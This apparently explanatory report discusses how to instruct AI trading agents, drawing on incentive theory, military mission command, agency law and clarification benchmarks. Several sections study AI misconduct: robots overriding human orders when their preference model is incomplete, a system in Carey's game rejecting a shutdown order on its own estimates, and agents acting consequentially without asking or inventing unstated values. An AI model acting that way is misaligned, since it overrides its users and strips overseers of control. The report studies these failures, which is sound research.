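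Others blamed a different cause, or several at once. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit," although he also described the markets going into shock after the sale. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* agrees with the report that buyers had disappeared but objects to blaming a slow trader for it. Regulators later accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of placing large sell orders he never meant to have filled. The CFTC's complaint, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, alleges that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash.

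*The Flash Crash* (2019) offers evidence for a different mechanism, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in line across markets. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices for the same stock had drifted apart between trading venues just before the crash, and the stocks where this happened first were the first to fall. Without traders to connect the markets, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in one venue, which *The Flash Crash* argues can be extremely expensive. Kyle and Obizhaeva, however, include the 2010 crash among five that each coincided with an unusually large sale.

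The order was probably one of several causes. For the company that placed it, how much the order contributed matters less than the fact that its program kept selling through the collapse, as instructed. No broker was earning extra commissions by speeding up the sales, and the program had no reputation to protect or rival to catch up with.

A saver's agent is far too small to move the S&P 500. But many small agents can together form a similar loop if they all treat activity as a reason to trade, as the agents that rushed to buy FEET did.

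## How do managers, armies and courts deal with orders that leave gaps?

The program that sold through the flash crash followed precise instructions. Employers, commanders and judges have long dealt with people who follow an instruction too literally or fill its gaps in ways nobody wanted. Much of what they have learned depends on people wanting bonuses or fearing lawsuits, so only part of it applies to an AI agent.

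### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

"On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", a 1975 essay by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes organizations whose rewards work against their aims. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them mainly for publishing. Kerr also wrote that American soldiers in the Second World War went home when their side won, which gave them a personal reason to help win. Soldiers in Vietnam went home when their tour of duty ended, whoever was winning, so it was in their interest to stay out of danger until then.

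Kerr's professors and soldiers respond to rewards because they want tenure or a flight home. A language model can go wrong in the same way without wanting a reward, if it treats the stated goal as the whole job. If a saver types "maximise profit" and hopes that her house deposit will be safe, the model may pursue profit without protecting the deposit.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organizations often have to serve contradictory goals, so a reward that looks foolish may be sensible. The saver also has conflicting goals, growth and safety. She could reasonably ask the agent only for growth if she protected the deposit in another way, such as by keeping most of it in a bank. Her mistake is to ask only for growth without any such protection.

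### When a weaker reward works better

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why many employees earn a fixed wage when economic theory seemed to recommend paying people for results. Home remodeling contracts also rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and homeowners hate them.

Their explanation is that a job usually has several parts, and the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor who divides his time between keeping to the schedule, which she can measure, and careful work, which she can't. He doesn't mind working ten hours a week, so he will do that for a fixed wage and divide the hours as she likes. If a week's work is worth $40 × (hours on the schedule) × (hours on careful work), she gets $1,000 when he spends five hours on each.

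Now she adds a bonus for speed. Every hour of careful work costs him some of the bonus, so he stops doing any. Even if the bonus persuades him to work fourteen hours, the week's work is worth nothing (40 × 14 × 0), so she does best to pay no bonus.

This case is extreme because careful work is essential and each hour on the schedule takes the place of exactly one hour of care. In milder cases a small bonus is best. If the homeowner can measure the schedule perfectly, she should set it at

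bonus = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × displacement)

where displacement is the amount of unmeasured work she loses for each extra hour of measured work. If an hour on the schedule is worth $60 to her, an hour of care is worth $80, and each extra hour on the schedule displaces half an hour of care, the best bonus is 60 − 40, or $20 an hour. If she ignored the effect on care, she would offer $60. The best bonus is usually smaller still when luck affects the measurement, because a cautious worker wants extra pay for bearing that risk.

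Fast-food chains fit this theory. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, companies such as McDonald's owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically received nothing extra for sales or profit. A large sales bonus could tempt a salaried manager to neglect the restaurant because, unlike a franchisee, he wouldn't bear the resulting loss in its value.

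The contractor acts as he does because he wants the bonus and has limited time and energy. A trading model doesn't want a bonus, and checking one more stock doesn't tire it. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that no incentives are needed when the two sides share an objective. But an agent whose goal includes only return will still sacrifice safety to get it, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The saver can't cut the agent's pay, but she can give profit less weight by writing something like "Keep the deposit safe, and earn what you can within that."

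They also show that an employer can get more of the work she wants either by rewarding it or by restricting the alternatives, and that she should restrict them most when the main work is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can be allowed some personal errands during the day because the commission gives him a reason to return to selling, while an official on a fixed salary lacks that incentive and should have less freedom. Trading skill is extremely hard to measure over a few months, so by analogy there is reason to limit a new agent to a short list of permitted activities.

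### Do specific goals help?

Over four decades, Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and other psychologists studied goals separately from pay and found that people usually perform better with a specific, challenging goal than when told to do their best. This finding seems to favor the instruction "earn 10% by June" over "trade on signals".

Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *Goals Gone Wild*, argue that this research has neglected the harm that such goals cause. Among their examples is Sears, which gave its auto repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour in the early 1990s. The staff overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs throughout the company. Another example is the bank Continental Illinois, which announced in 1976 that within five years it would lend as much as any other bank. It bought risky loans from smaller banks, and after many borrowers defaulted, the government had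 to rescue it.

Ford wanted a car that weighed less than 2,000 pounds, cost less than $2,000 and was ready for sale in 1970. The Pinto met those targets, but managers had signed off on safety checks that nobody had carried out, and a collision could set the car on fire.

Ordóñez and colleagues also cite experiments. In one, students proofread a paragraph with both grammatical mistakes and obvious errors of fact or content. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those told to correct one kind. In a stock-picking task, people with difficult goals for both quantity and quality sacrificed quality. In other experiments, people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier gambles than people with easier or vaguer goals.

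Locke and Latham replied with a paper and asked in its title whether the critics had "abandoned good scholarship", according to CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild*. They accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and asked whether a study in which goals led people to cheat was typical.

In a rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), the critics agreed that the cheating result was not typical, but said this was because so few experiments had given people a chance to cheat. They also added an anecdote about General Motors, which in 2002 had 28.2% of the American market for cars and light trucks and set a goal of 29%. Executives wore pins with the number 29, and the company offered more interest-free loans, losing money on each vehicle. The critics wrote that anecdotes can't prove that goals cause harm, but can show researchers where to look for it.

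Locke and Latham have a point about the company cases, because General Motors and Enron, another of the critics' examples, had many problems besides their goals, and nobody knows how many companies set similar targets and did well. The experiments are better evidence, and the two sides' findings are compatible. IZA World of Labor's *Goal setting and worker motivation* reports that goals raise performance, especially on simple tasks (which trading is not), but that overambitious goals may lead to excessive risk-taking.

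The dispute also shows that a goal can be specific and still leave out most of what matters. "Double the money by June" is much more specific than "trade on signals", but it doesn't cover borrowing, costs or losses, and it would probably do more damage.

Some of these harms happen only when the worker has something to gain. The Sears staff had a quota to meet, and people who cheat in experiments want to look successful or earn a reward. But a worker can also cause harm just by taking the goal literally, as the proofreaders did when they left errors in the text and gained nothing by it. An engineer with no stake in the Pinto could have neglected its fuel tank if he believed that weight, price and date were the whole assignment.

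A challenging goal helps people mainly by making them try harder and persist for longer. A model that runs on a schedule will read every price table it receives, whether or not it has a challenging goal. A user who gives it an ambitious profit target therefore accepts the risks of such targets and probably gets much less of the benefit. In the gambling experiments, some models went bankrupt more often when they had to set themselves a target, which is consistent with this.

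Goals can lead people to stop working once they meet them, which troubles managers but could help the saver. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, many New York taxi drivers aim to earn twice the cost of renting the cab each day. On rainy days they reach that amount early and go home, when people most want taxis. A trading agent that stopped once it reached its target would avoid some unnecessary trades and risk, as long as it didn't then raise the target.

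Ordóñez and colleagues end with ten questions for managers to consider before setting a goal. Their advice includes stating how much risk is acceptable and making sure the goal covers everything critical to success. It is practical for a saver to state an acceptable level of risk, but no goal can cover everything critical to success, for the same reasons that no contract is complete.

### Orders that include the reason

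A military commander doesn't know what her subordinates will find when they carry out her orders, and she may not be able to reach them when they find it. Armies have dealt with this through an approach that the Prussian army developed in the nineteenth century and that American and British forces now call *mission command*. The commander explains what she wants to achieve and why, sets limits, and lets her subordinates decide how to achieve it.

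Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge so that a supply convoy can cross by noon. At ten, the convoy crosses somewhere else. If his orders mention only the bridge, he may stay and lose soldiers for nothing, but if he knows about the convoy, he can leave the bridge and protect the convoy instead. The program in the flash crash, like a captain who knows only about the bridge, had an instruction without the purpose behind it.

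Under the U.S. Army's 2019 manual on mission command, ADP 6-0, the central part of an order is the *commander's intent*. It covers the operation's purpose, the key tasks and the *end state*, meaning the conditions that should exist when the operation is over. Subordinates must use their initiative within that intent, including when the original plan no longer fits the situation. Orders also contain boundaries, deadlines and prohibitions that limit this initiative.

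The saver could rewrite "trade on signals" in this form:

- **Purpose:** This money is for a house deposit due on April 1. I would like it to grow, but having the deposit matters more.
- **End state:** On April 1 the account holds at least $9,500, all in cash.
- **Limits:** Do not borrow, and do not buy options or futures. Put no more than 5% of the account into any one company. Spend no more than $50 on trading costs. If the account falls to $9,600, sell everything and tell me.
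- **Method:** Choose the signals, the stocks and the timing yourself. Holding cash is fine.

The agent still decides which signals to use, how strong they must be and when to sell. The order sets limits on position size, trading costs and losses, and it allows the agent to do nothing. The cost limit also restricts how often the agent can trade, without setting a maximum number of trades.

The purpose and end state help the agent make decisions that the limits don't settle, such as how much to hold in stocks in total. Suppose the agent starts six months before April and the saver can accept one chance in twenty of missing the $9,500. If stocks have a volatility of 20% a year and the agent ignores any expected gain, it can calculate that it should hold no more than about 21% of the account in stocks. If she could accept only one chance in a hundred, the maximum would be 15%. She hasn't yet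 specified which risk she accepts, so even a careful order leaves a gap, though a much smaller one than before.

### What the method takes for granted

Mission command depends on shared training. Officers learn the same doctrine and practise together, and words such as "seize" and "secure" have official definitions. When a commander leaves something out of an order, she has a fair idea how her subordinates will fill it in.

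A language model has some of this background. It can define a stop-loss, and it was trained on a great deal of writing about how careful and reckless people invest. But that training was general and didn't cover how this saver reacts to a loss, and the model has access to what she told it yesterday only if the harness stored it. "Signal" and "moderate risk" also have no official definitions, so she and the model can interpret them differently.

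Mutual trust is harder to reproduce. A commander learns to trust a captain by watching him make decisions, often in exercises where mistakes do little harm. The saver can run an agent with pretend money, which would soon show whether it stays within her limits but not whether it has any skill. Even a good record may stop being useful if the company replaces the underlying model, since a new model may interpret the same order differently.

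The captain must also trust his commander not to punish every honest mistake, or he will wait for instructions instead of using his judgment. A model has no career to protect, so the saver doesn't need to give it that reassurance. But the captain and his soldiers will suffer if he is reckless, which gives him another reason for care that the model lacks.

Military subordinates can see the battlefield, so they usually know more than the commander about the facts that matter most at the time. But the saver's agent won't know if she loses her job or if the seller wants the deposit a month earlier, so she has to keep the order up to date.

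Under the doctrine, commanders should keep tighter control when subordinates are inexperienced or when trust and shared understanding are weak. By that standard, a new agent should begin with detailed orders and little discretion, the opposite of "trade on signals". Commanders also often have subordinates explain how they intend to carry out an order before they begin. A saver can likewise have the agent write out its planned position sizes and its reasons for selling, which would expose many misunderstandings before they cost money.

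The doctrine describes how an army wants its people to work, and nobody has shown that orders in this form make trading agents safer. The evidence for adopting it is indirect and includes the finding that models became more cautious when told that the money belonged to retired teachers.

### What counts as permission in court

When an agent fills a gap badly, a court may have to decide who bears the loss. American judges often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under its rule, an agent has authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, given what she has said, her objectives and the circumstances. The agent must actually hold this belief, and it must be reasonable for someone in the agent's position.

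Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, illustrate the rule with an office assistant. His boss tells him to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before he can ask anything. He sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the Postal Service $75. He probably has authority to choose FedEx, because the document is urgent and his boss said nothing about cost. If she had set a $100 limit, he would have exceeded his authority and, as Riedl and Desai explain in their earlier paper, would have had to pay the extra $50 himself.

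Authority to do a job includes authority to do what the job normally requires. Desai and Riedl cite a Texas case, *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio*, about recruiting workers for a remote chicken-processing plant. The court held that authority to recruit and hire them included authority to deal with their housing and transport.

Suppose a human agent, told only to "trade on signals", uses the saver's $10,000 to hold $50,000 of stock. Her silence about borrowing doesn't settle whether he may do it. Trading on signals doesn't require leverage the way a remote plant requires housing for its workers. The Restatement's commentary also treats some acts as warning signs that the principal would not have agreed, including acts that have significant legal consequences for her beyond the transaction she requested. Taking on a large debt is probably one of them. If the agent knows that she is an ordinary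 saver with an ordinary account, it would be hard to argue that he reasonably believed she wanted him to borrow.

The agent would have a much better case if she had either opened an account on a cryptocurrency futures exchange, where most traders use leverage, and written "be aggressive", or watched him use leverage for months without objecting. Desai and Riedl point out that a principal who grants broad discretion may regret it but is still bound by what the agent reasonably did with it.

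The rule protects her less against some other losses. An agent who puts the whole $10,000 into one chip stock, without borrowing, might also have exceeded his authority, but the argument is weaker. If she never told him about the house deposit, he can't be at fault for ignoring it, because whether he acted reasonably depends on what he knew at the time.

Overtrading would be even harder for the client to challenge as unauthorized, since an instruction to trade on signals plainly authorizes each trade. She would have a better argument that her agent breached his separate duty of care. That duty requires the competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar work, and holds agents with special skills to a higher standard. A professional who ran up costs of 24% a year would have trouble meeting it.

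### Applying the rule to software

If the leveraged stock fell 10%, the saver would lose $5,000 instead of $1,000. A human agent who had no authority to borrow might owe her the $4,000 difference, by analogy with the extra $50 for the courier. A program has no money to pay with and, as Kolt argues, penalties don't deter it. Desai and Riedl add that agency law assumes the agent has agreed to act for the principal, which a program can't do.

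The saver could try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent, but Desai and Riedl expect its terms of service to include a disclaimer that the agent may not work perfectly. She may not be able to cancel the trade either, because nobody could safely deal with agents if principals could keep the profitable deals and disown the others. A broker that filled an order from a program she had connected to her account could make this argument against her.

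Legal scholars disagree about how to respond. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions and would hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards of care. Jonathan Zittrain has called for controls on agents before they cause serious harm. Desai and Riedl think such fears overlook the protections already built into online commerce. An AI agent can buy something only through an *application programming interface* (API), the set of requests that another company's software will accept, and the seller decides what those requests are.

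One proposal is to use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, and to rely on engineering to prevent them. The API can restrict what an AI agent can do, and developers can train models to be loyal to the user. This could work better than the threat of punishment, because a broker's software can reject an order that violates the instructions, whereas a human agent is punished only after ignoring them.

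For leverage, though, the safeguard depends on an exchange that may have little reason to apply it. If the exchange charges a percentage of each position, it earns five times as much when a customer uses 5x leverage as when the customer uses none. It would be willing to accept the order, and the API would allow it.

The rule for reading instructions may be the most useful part of agency law for AI agents. A developer can train or test a model on whether a reasonable agent with the same information would think the user had agreed to a trade. This doesn't require the model to consent to anything or fear a penalty. Some AI developers already publish rules for interpreting what users want. Desai and Riedl also propose that agents explain their actions to users beforehand, so that users can prevent mistakes, and afterwards, so that they can correct them. For a leveraged trade, the explanation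 has to come beforehand, because the saver can't reverse a liquidation.

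## When should the agent ask instead of acting?

The office assistant who paid $150 for FedEx couldn't ask about the price because his boss had already picked up the phone. A trading agent can usually message its user and wait for an answer. But the user delegated the trading partly to save time, and answering questions takes time. Whether the agent should ask depends on what the user might have meant and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

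### Treating the instruction as evidence

An agent has a reason to ask questions if it treats "maximise profit" as evidence of a goal that only the user knows, rather than as the definition of that goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a mathematical model that researchers now call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same setting and receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. The human knows her goal, but the robot has only a list of goals she might have, with a probability for each. When she acts, the robot raises the probability of the goals that would make her action sensible and lowers the others. Then it takes the action with the best average result across the list.

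In the paper's example, the human makes two office items by hand, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that she probably prefers staples and makes 90 more. But she may prefer them only slightly, valuing each staple at 0.51 and each paperclip at 0.49. Making two staples is then worth 1.02 to her, and the robot's 90 staples add 45.9. Making one of each is worth 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, which adds 50. She does better to give up the 0.02 and teach the robot what she wants. A saver could likewise turn down an early trade that she mildly likes, so that her agent doesn't conclude she wants many more like it.

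The robot has no desires of its own, so anything that goes wrong comes from what it doesn't know about the human's.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied the same reasoning to written goals. In their example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava because she doesn't expect any. A robot that takes her formula literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route. A better robot considers which goals would have led Alice to write that formula for the terrain she had in mind. She would have written the same formula whether her goal forbade lava or ignored it, so the robot should conclude that it doesn't know what she thinks about lava.

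In mathematical terms, the chance that a person writes a particular instruction is proportional to

exp(β × true value of the results it gives in the situations she had in mind)

Here β measures how good she is at choosing instructions. If β is zero, the agent can learn nothing about her goal from her instructions. If it is high, she rarely writes instructions that would serve her badly in a situation she foresaw.

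Suppose the saver tries her agent with pretend money in a month when prices only rise, and then writes "maximise profit". The instruction would have served a cautious user as well as a bold one, so it is no evidence of how she feels about losses. If the agent thought there was a 30% chance that she was bold, it should still think so. Suppose instead that prices fell 15% during the trial and she wrote the same thing. If a cautious user would have been only a fifth as likely as a bold one to write that, the agent should raise its estimate of the chance that she is bold to 68%.

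The agent must still decide what to do when the remaining readings conflict. In the 2017 paper, the robot picks the plan whose worst result across all the plausible goals is the least bad. In small grid simulations, it usually went around the lava. It would also have avoided a giant pot of gold that Alice had forgotten to mention, because this kind of caution rules out good surprises as well as bad ones.

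The cautious choice also depends on the starting point from which the agent measures gains and losses. If the saver already owns stocks, caution may mean selling everything when the agent measures from cash, or leaving everything alone when it measures from her current portfolio. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when the robot compared its options with what it would have done in the familiar terrain, but they expected the right comparison to depend on the situation. They thought follow-up questions to the designer would be key to fixing badly stated goals.

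### When the right reading is missing

All this assumes that the user's real goal, or something close to it, is on the agent's list. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated what happens when it isn't. A human who sometimes made mistakes gave orders, and the robot could override an order if it thought it knew what she really wanted. With a good model of her preferences, the robot served her better than one that always obeyed, because it could catch her mistakes. But when the model left out things she cared about, the robot became overconfident and disobeyed too often, and she could have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Including irrelevant considerations in the model did much less harm. The robot was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still learned her preferences in the end.

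For example, an agent might consider several interpretations of a saver's goal that differ only in how much risk she will accept for a higher return. In March, she tells it to sell everything because her house deposit is due. None of these interpretations explains why she would sell good investments, so the agent may decide that she is panicking.

Milli and colleagues suggest a check for this. The robot obeys its first ten or so orders even if it disagrees with them, and counts how many make sense under at least one of its interpretations of what the person wants. If several don't, its list of interpretations is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying.

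More evidence doesn't necessarily correct the error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a simple game in which a programming error sometimes makes an AI system mistake a loss of 50 for a gain of 54. The programming error does damage in only 5% of games, but then the system takes the losing action whatever the human tells it. The average loss across all games is 2.5 per game, more than the other 95% can earn.

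Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help if the system can weigh that order against its own estimates, because it will reject the order for the same reason. The game becomes worth playing again if the system must follow the order and can't avoid the point where the human can give it. Carey concludes that safety shouldn't depend on every part of a system's beliefs being correct, and that it would be better to depend on one small component that engineers have verified.

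The theory's assumptions also don't fully match today's trading agents. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), work on assistance games assumes that both sides know the probabilities the robot starts with. A saver doesn't know what her agent assumes about people who write "trade on signals". Language models also don't normally keep an explicit list of possible goals. Most earlier experiments used about ten possible goals or fewer, although *AssistanceZero* (2025) applied the method to a setting with about 10^400. So the theory is more useful for judging what an agent should do than for predicting what it will do.

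### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent thinks its user is 70% likely to be cautious and 30% likely to be bold. The table shows what each way of trading is worth to the user.

| What the agent does | If she is cautious (70%) | If she is bold (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades boldly | −40 | 10 | −25 |
| Trades carefully | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Asks, then does what suits her | 5 | 10 | 6.5 |

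If the agent doesn't ask, it should trade carefully, which is worth 3.5. Trading with the user's answer is worth 6.5, so the agent should ask if being asked makes the user worse off by less than 3. The cautious user gets careful trading either way, so the gain comes entirely from the bold user, who would otherwise miss out on 10.

That assumes the agent would otherwise have traded carefully. If it would have traded boldly instead, perhaps because it took "maximise profit" literally, the question is worth 31.5. Such an agent may therefore be the least likely to see a reason to ask, even though it most needs to.

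A question can be worth asking even when the agent is fairly sure of the answer. In this example, a question is worth the most, about 8.2, when the agent is 82% sure that the user is bold. At that point, bold and careful trading have the same average value, and the agent can't do well by guessing.

Asking is more valuable when losses are irreversible, because the agent can't rely on trying something and seeing how the user reacts. Suppose the agent starts boldly, and a cautious user notices and stops it after losing only 1. If the agent then trades carefully and earns her 5, she finishes 4 ahead. In this case, starting boldly is worth 5.8 on average, and asking first adds only 0.7. If the first mistake instead costs 40 and can't be undone, asking adds 3.

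The size of the loss matters even when the agent is confident. If it is 95% sure that the user is bold, asking is worth 0.75 when a mistake costs 10, 2.25 when it costs 40, and 9.5 when it costs 400.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) says agents should be able to recognize when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to query. It also groups financial trades with deleting a database, as irreversible acts that need stricter controls than drafting an email. Some trades are easier to undo than others, though. An agent that buys $200 of a large company's stock by mistake can usually sell it minutes later for a small loss, but it can't reverse a liquidation or restore a lost house deposit in time for a spring purchase.

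Frequent questions can cost the user more than the answers are worth. Suppose the stakes are a tenth of those in the table and each question costs the user 1. A question about a single trade is then worth only 0.3, so the agent shouldn't ask it. But if one answer settles the matter for 45 similar trades, it is worth 13.5. If the agent asks before every trade, the questions cost 45 and the benefit is still 13.5, which leaves the user worse off than if the agent had never asked. An agent should therefore ask early, and about things that affect many trades, such as how large a loss the user can accept.

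Waiting for an answer has drawbacks too, particularly at night. An agent considering a new purchase loses only the opportunity if it waits. But waiting is risky when a leveraged position is already falling, so the agent needs to ask the user what to do in that case before it opens the position.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 6,623 reports of problems with AI agents from Reddit, mostly from communities interested in coding. In 4.2% of them, the agent had taken a consequential step without asking, and in 1.2% it had asked when it should have gone ahead. These figures don't show how common each problem is, because people post about what annoys or alarms them. When 73 experienced users rated the problems, they considered unnecessary questions among the least serious, and a failure to ask more serious and harder to notice.

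### What the developers tell their models

The main AI companies have adopted parts of this approach. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. Under the October 2026 version, models should serve what people value, within limits the company sets, and should treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. This is close to treating an instruction as evidence. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need to use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

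In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to consider goals and standards that the user hasn't stated. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to reverse. Anthropic says pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

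A trading agent that followed either set of rules well would probably ask the saver when she needs her money. But the rules rely on the model to notice that something important is missing.

### Do models notice and ask?

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier test in which agents tended to invent the values that a request left out instead of asking for them. It also describes a test in which all ten models asked too few questions, and the problem grew worse as conversations went on.

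Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much failing to ask hurts performance on programming tasks. They had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions of 500 well-described software problems, removing details that a programmer would need. A simulated user had the full version and would answer questions about it. The models didn't ask unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt required questions, the rate of solved problems rose by up to 74%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full descriptions. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were good at telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, with accuracies of 89% and 84%.

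Those models are old, and the simulated user was always available, which makes asking look easier than it is. But later models also differ in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three of them in 100 sessions each on tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came about halfway through the work on average. A programmer can often discard half-finished code, but a trading agent that waits that long to ask about losses may already have lost money.

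Models can fail at tasks they could do with the right information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models that received all the necessary facts at the start solved 86% to 91% of database tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide when to ask for those facts, the best model solved 38%. On software tasks, the best result fell from 88% to 12%.

The newest models ask more often, but many of their questions are about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) had AI agents do computer tasks for simulated users who left out some of their requirements. On tasks that involved finding information, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about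 something the user had already said.

The user's wording made a large difference on tasks that involved taking actions. Agents checked with the user in 78% of cases, mostly just to confirm, when she had asked to review the work first, and in 16% when she had told them to act.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the worked example. Four leading models were given 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, with some facts missing. Some of the missing facts would change the best plan, while others were worded similarly but made no difference. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so they barely distinguished a question worth 3 from one worth nothing. Their first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks when facts were missing, compared with 5% to 28% when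 they had all the facts.

Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't help much. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested whether agents ask about standing rules that will matter in later tasks. When the test forced the models to ask, most found such a rule with only 6% to 10% of their questions. Four models that had asked without being forced did so with 10% to 22%. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful.

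Training seems more promising. Li and colleagues trained a small model by scoring each question by how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. They also rewarded the model for asking when a query was ambiguous and answering when it wasn't. The trained model beat the best rival method on three question-answering tests, even though that method used a larger model. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a similar rule, that an agent should ask only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and help it use its tools.

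A trading agent should choose questions by how much the answers could improve the saver's results, not just by how much they reduce its uncertainty. Asking which chip maker she likes best would tell it something about her wishes but may hardly affect her results, whereas asking when she needs the money could change every trade. To tell these questions apart, the agent needs to estimate how much each possible answer would be worth, as in the table.

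### What models fill in when they can't ask

*AlphaForgeBench* shows how much depends on the model when a trading request is vague. Its 270 structured requests have three levels of detail. The first gives complete rules for buying and selling. The second outlines a strategy but leaves out numbers, such as the threshold for a signal. The third gives only a general investment goal. Six models each turned the requests into trading programs. Software then tested the programs on prices from 2021 to 2025 for five American stocks and two cryptocurrencies. The table shows the range of the models' average results.

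| What the request contained | Sharpe ratio | Volatility per year |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rules | 0.53 to 0.56 | 22% to 23% |
| An outline without the numbers | 0.37 to 0.60 | 13% to 23% |
| Only a goal | 0.33 to 0.73 | 14% to 33% |

It hardly mattered which model wrote the program when the rules were complete. When the models were given only a goal, the gap between the best and worst Sharpe ratios was 14 times as large, and the riskiest model's programs were more than twice as volatile as the safest one's. The programs' largest drawdowns averaged 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 10.5% for GPT-5.2, so a user who gave both models the same goal would have taken very different risks without choosing either level of risk.

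The extra freedom didn't always hurt results. Gemini 3 Pro had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 with complete rules and 0.73 with only a goal. But the test may have favored programs that took more risk, because these assets mostly rose over the period and the models may have learned that in training. The programs also couldn't borrow or bet on falling prices, which limited the damage from a bad guess. The models had to answer a single prompt with finished code, so the test measures how they fill gaps in the instructions, not whether they would have asked first.

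### Asking everything at the start

In Project Deal, Anthropic's marketplace for employees' belongings, Claude asked all its questions at the start. It interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, at what prices, and how to negotiate. The agents never consulted the employees again, even to approve a sale. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and 46% of participants said in a later survey that they would pay for such a service.

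The asking prices employees gave in their interviews seem to have affected the results more than their instructions about style. Sellers who wanted hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their asking prices, which were about $26 higher. The agents did follow instructions about style. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, his agent played the part throughout. An asking price gave an agent a specific number to use in every negotiation, although the sellers with higher prices may also have had more valuable things to sell.

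A short interview can also miss something obvious. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. One question before the purchase would have prevented this, but the agents had no way to ask. The mistake did little harm in a small market for used belongings. Anthropic notes that the setup doesn't reflect how it thinks people should use agents in the real world.

A trading agent could start with a similar interview, asking for facts such as the date and size of the house deposit and whether the agent may borrow. People can state these more easily than their attitude to risk. The agent would also need to ask again when something happens that her answers didn't cover. For example, if she never said what to do after a 10% loss, the agent should ask whether to stop before it adds to the position.

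## Which written mandates and limits work?

Pension funds, charities and wealthy families usually give their human money managers a written *investment policy statement*. It sets the objective, when the client will need the money, which assets the manager may buy, the largest acceptable loss, a limit on turnover, and dates for reviewing results. The manager still picks the investments, but both sides can tell if he breaks the terms. A saver could give an AI system the same kind of document instead of telling it to "trade on signals".

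### "Trade on signals", rewritten

Suppose the saver has moved her house deposit to a bank and wants an agent to trade a separate $10,000. Her mandate might look like this.

| Line | Instruction | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Earn more than a money-market fund, after all costs. Leaving everything in that fund is fine. | May it do nothing? |
| Horizon | I won't need this money before 2032. | How long can it wait for a recovery? |
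| Permitted assets | Shares in S&P 500 companies and the money-market fund. No borrowing, short selling, options, futures or cryptocurrency. | What may it buy, and may it use leverage? |
| Signal | A company has raised its own profit forecast in the past two days. Ignore everything else. | Which signals count? |
| Threshold | Buy only if you expect to gain at least twice the cost of buying and selling. | How strong must a signal be? |
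| Size | At most $500 in one company, and ten companies at a time. | How large may positions be, singly and together? |
| Exit | Sell after 30 days, or at once if the share falls 8% below what you paid. | When should it sell? |
| Turnover and costs | Buy at most $20,000 of shares a year. Spend at most $100 a year, including data and model fees. | How often may it trade, and which costs count? |
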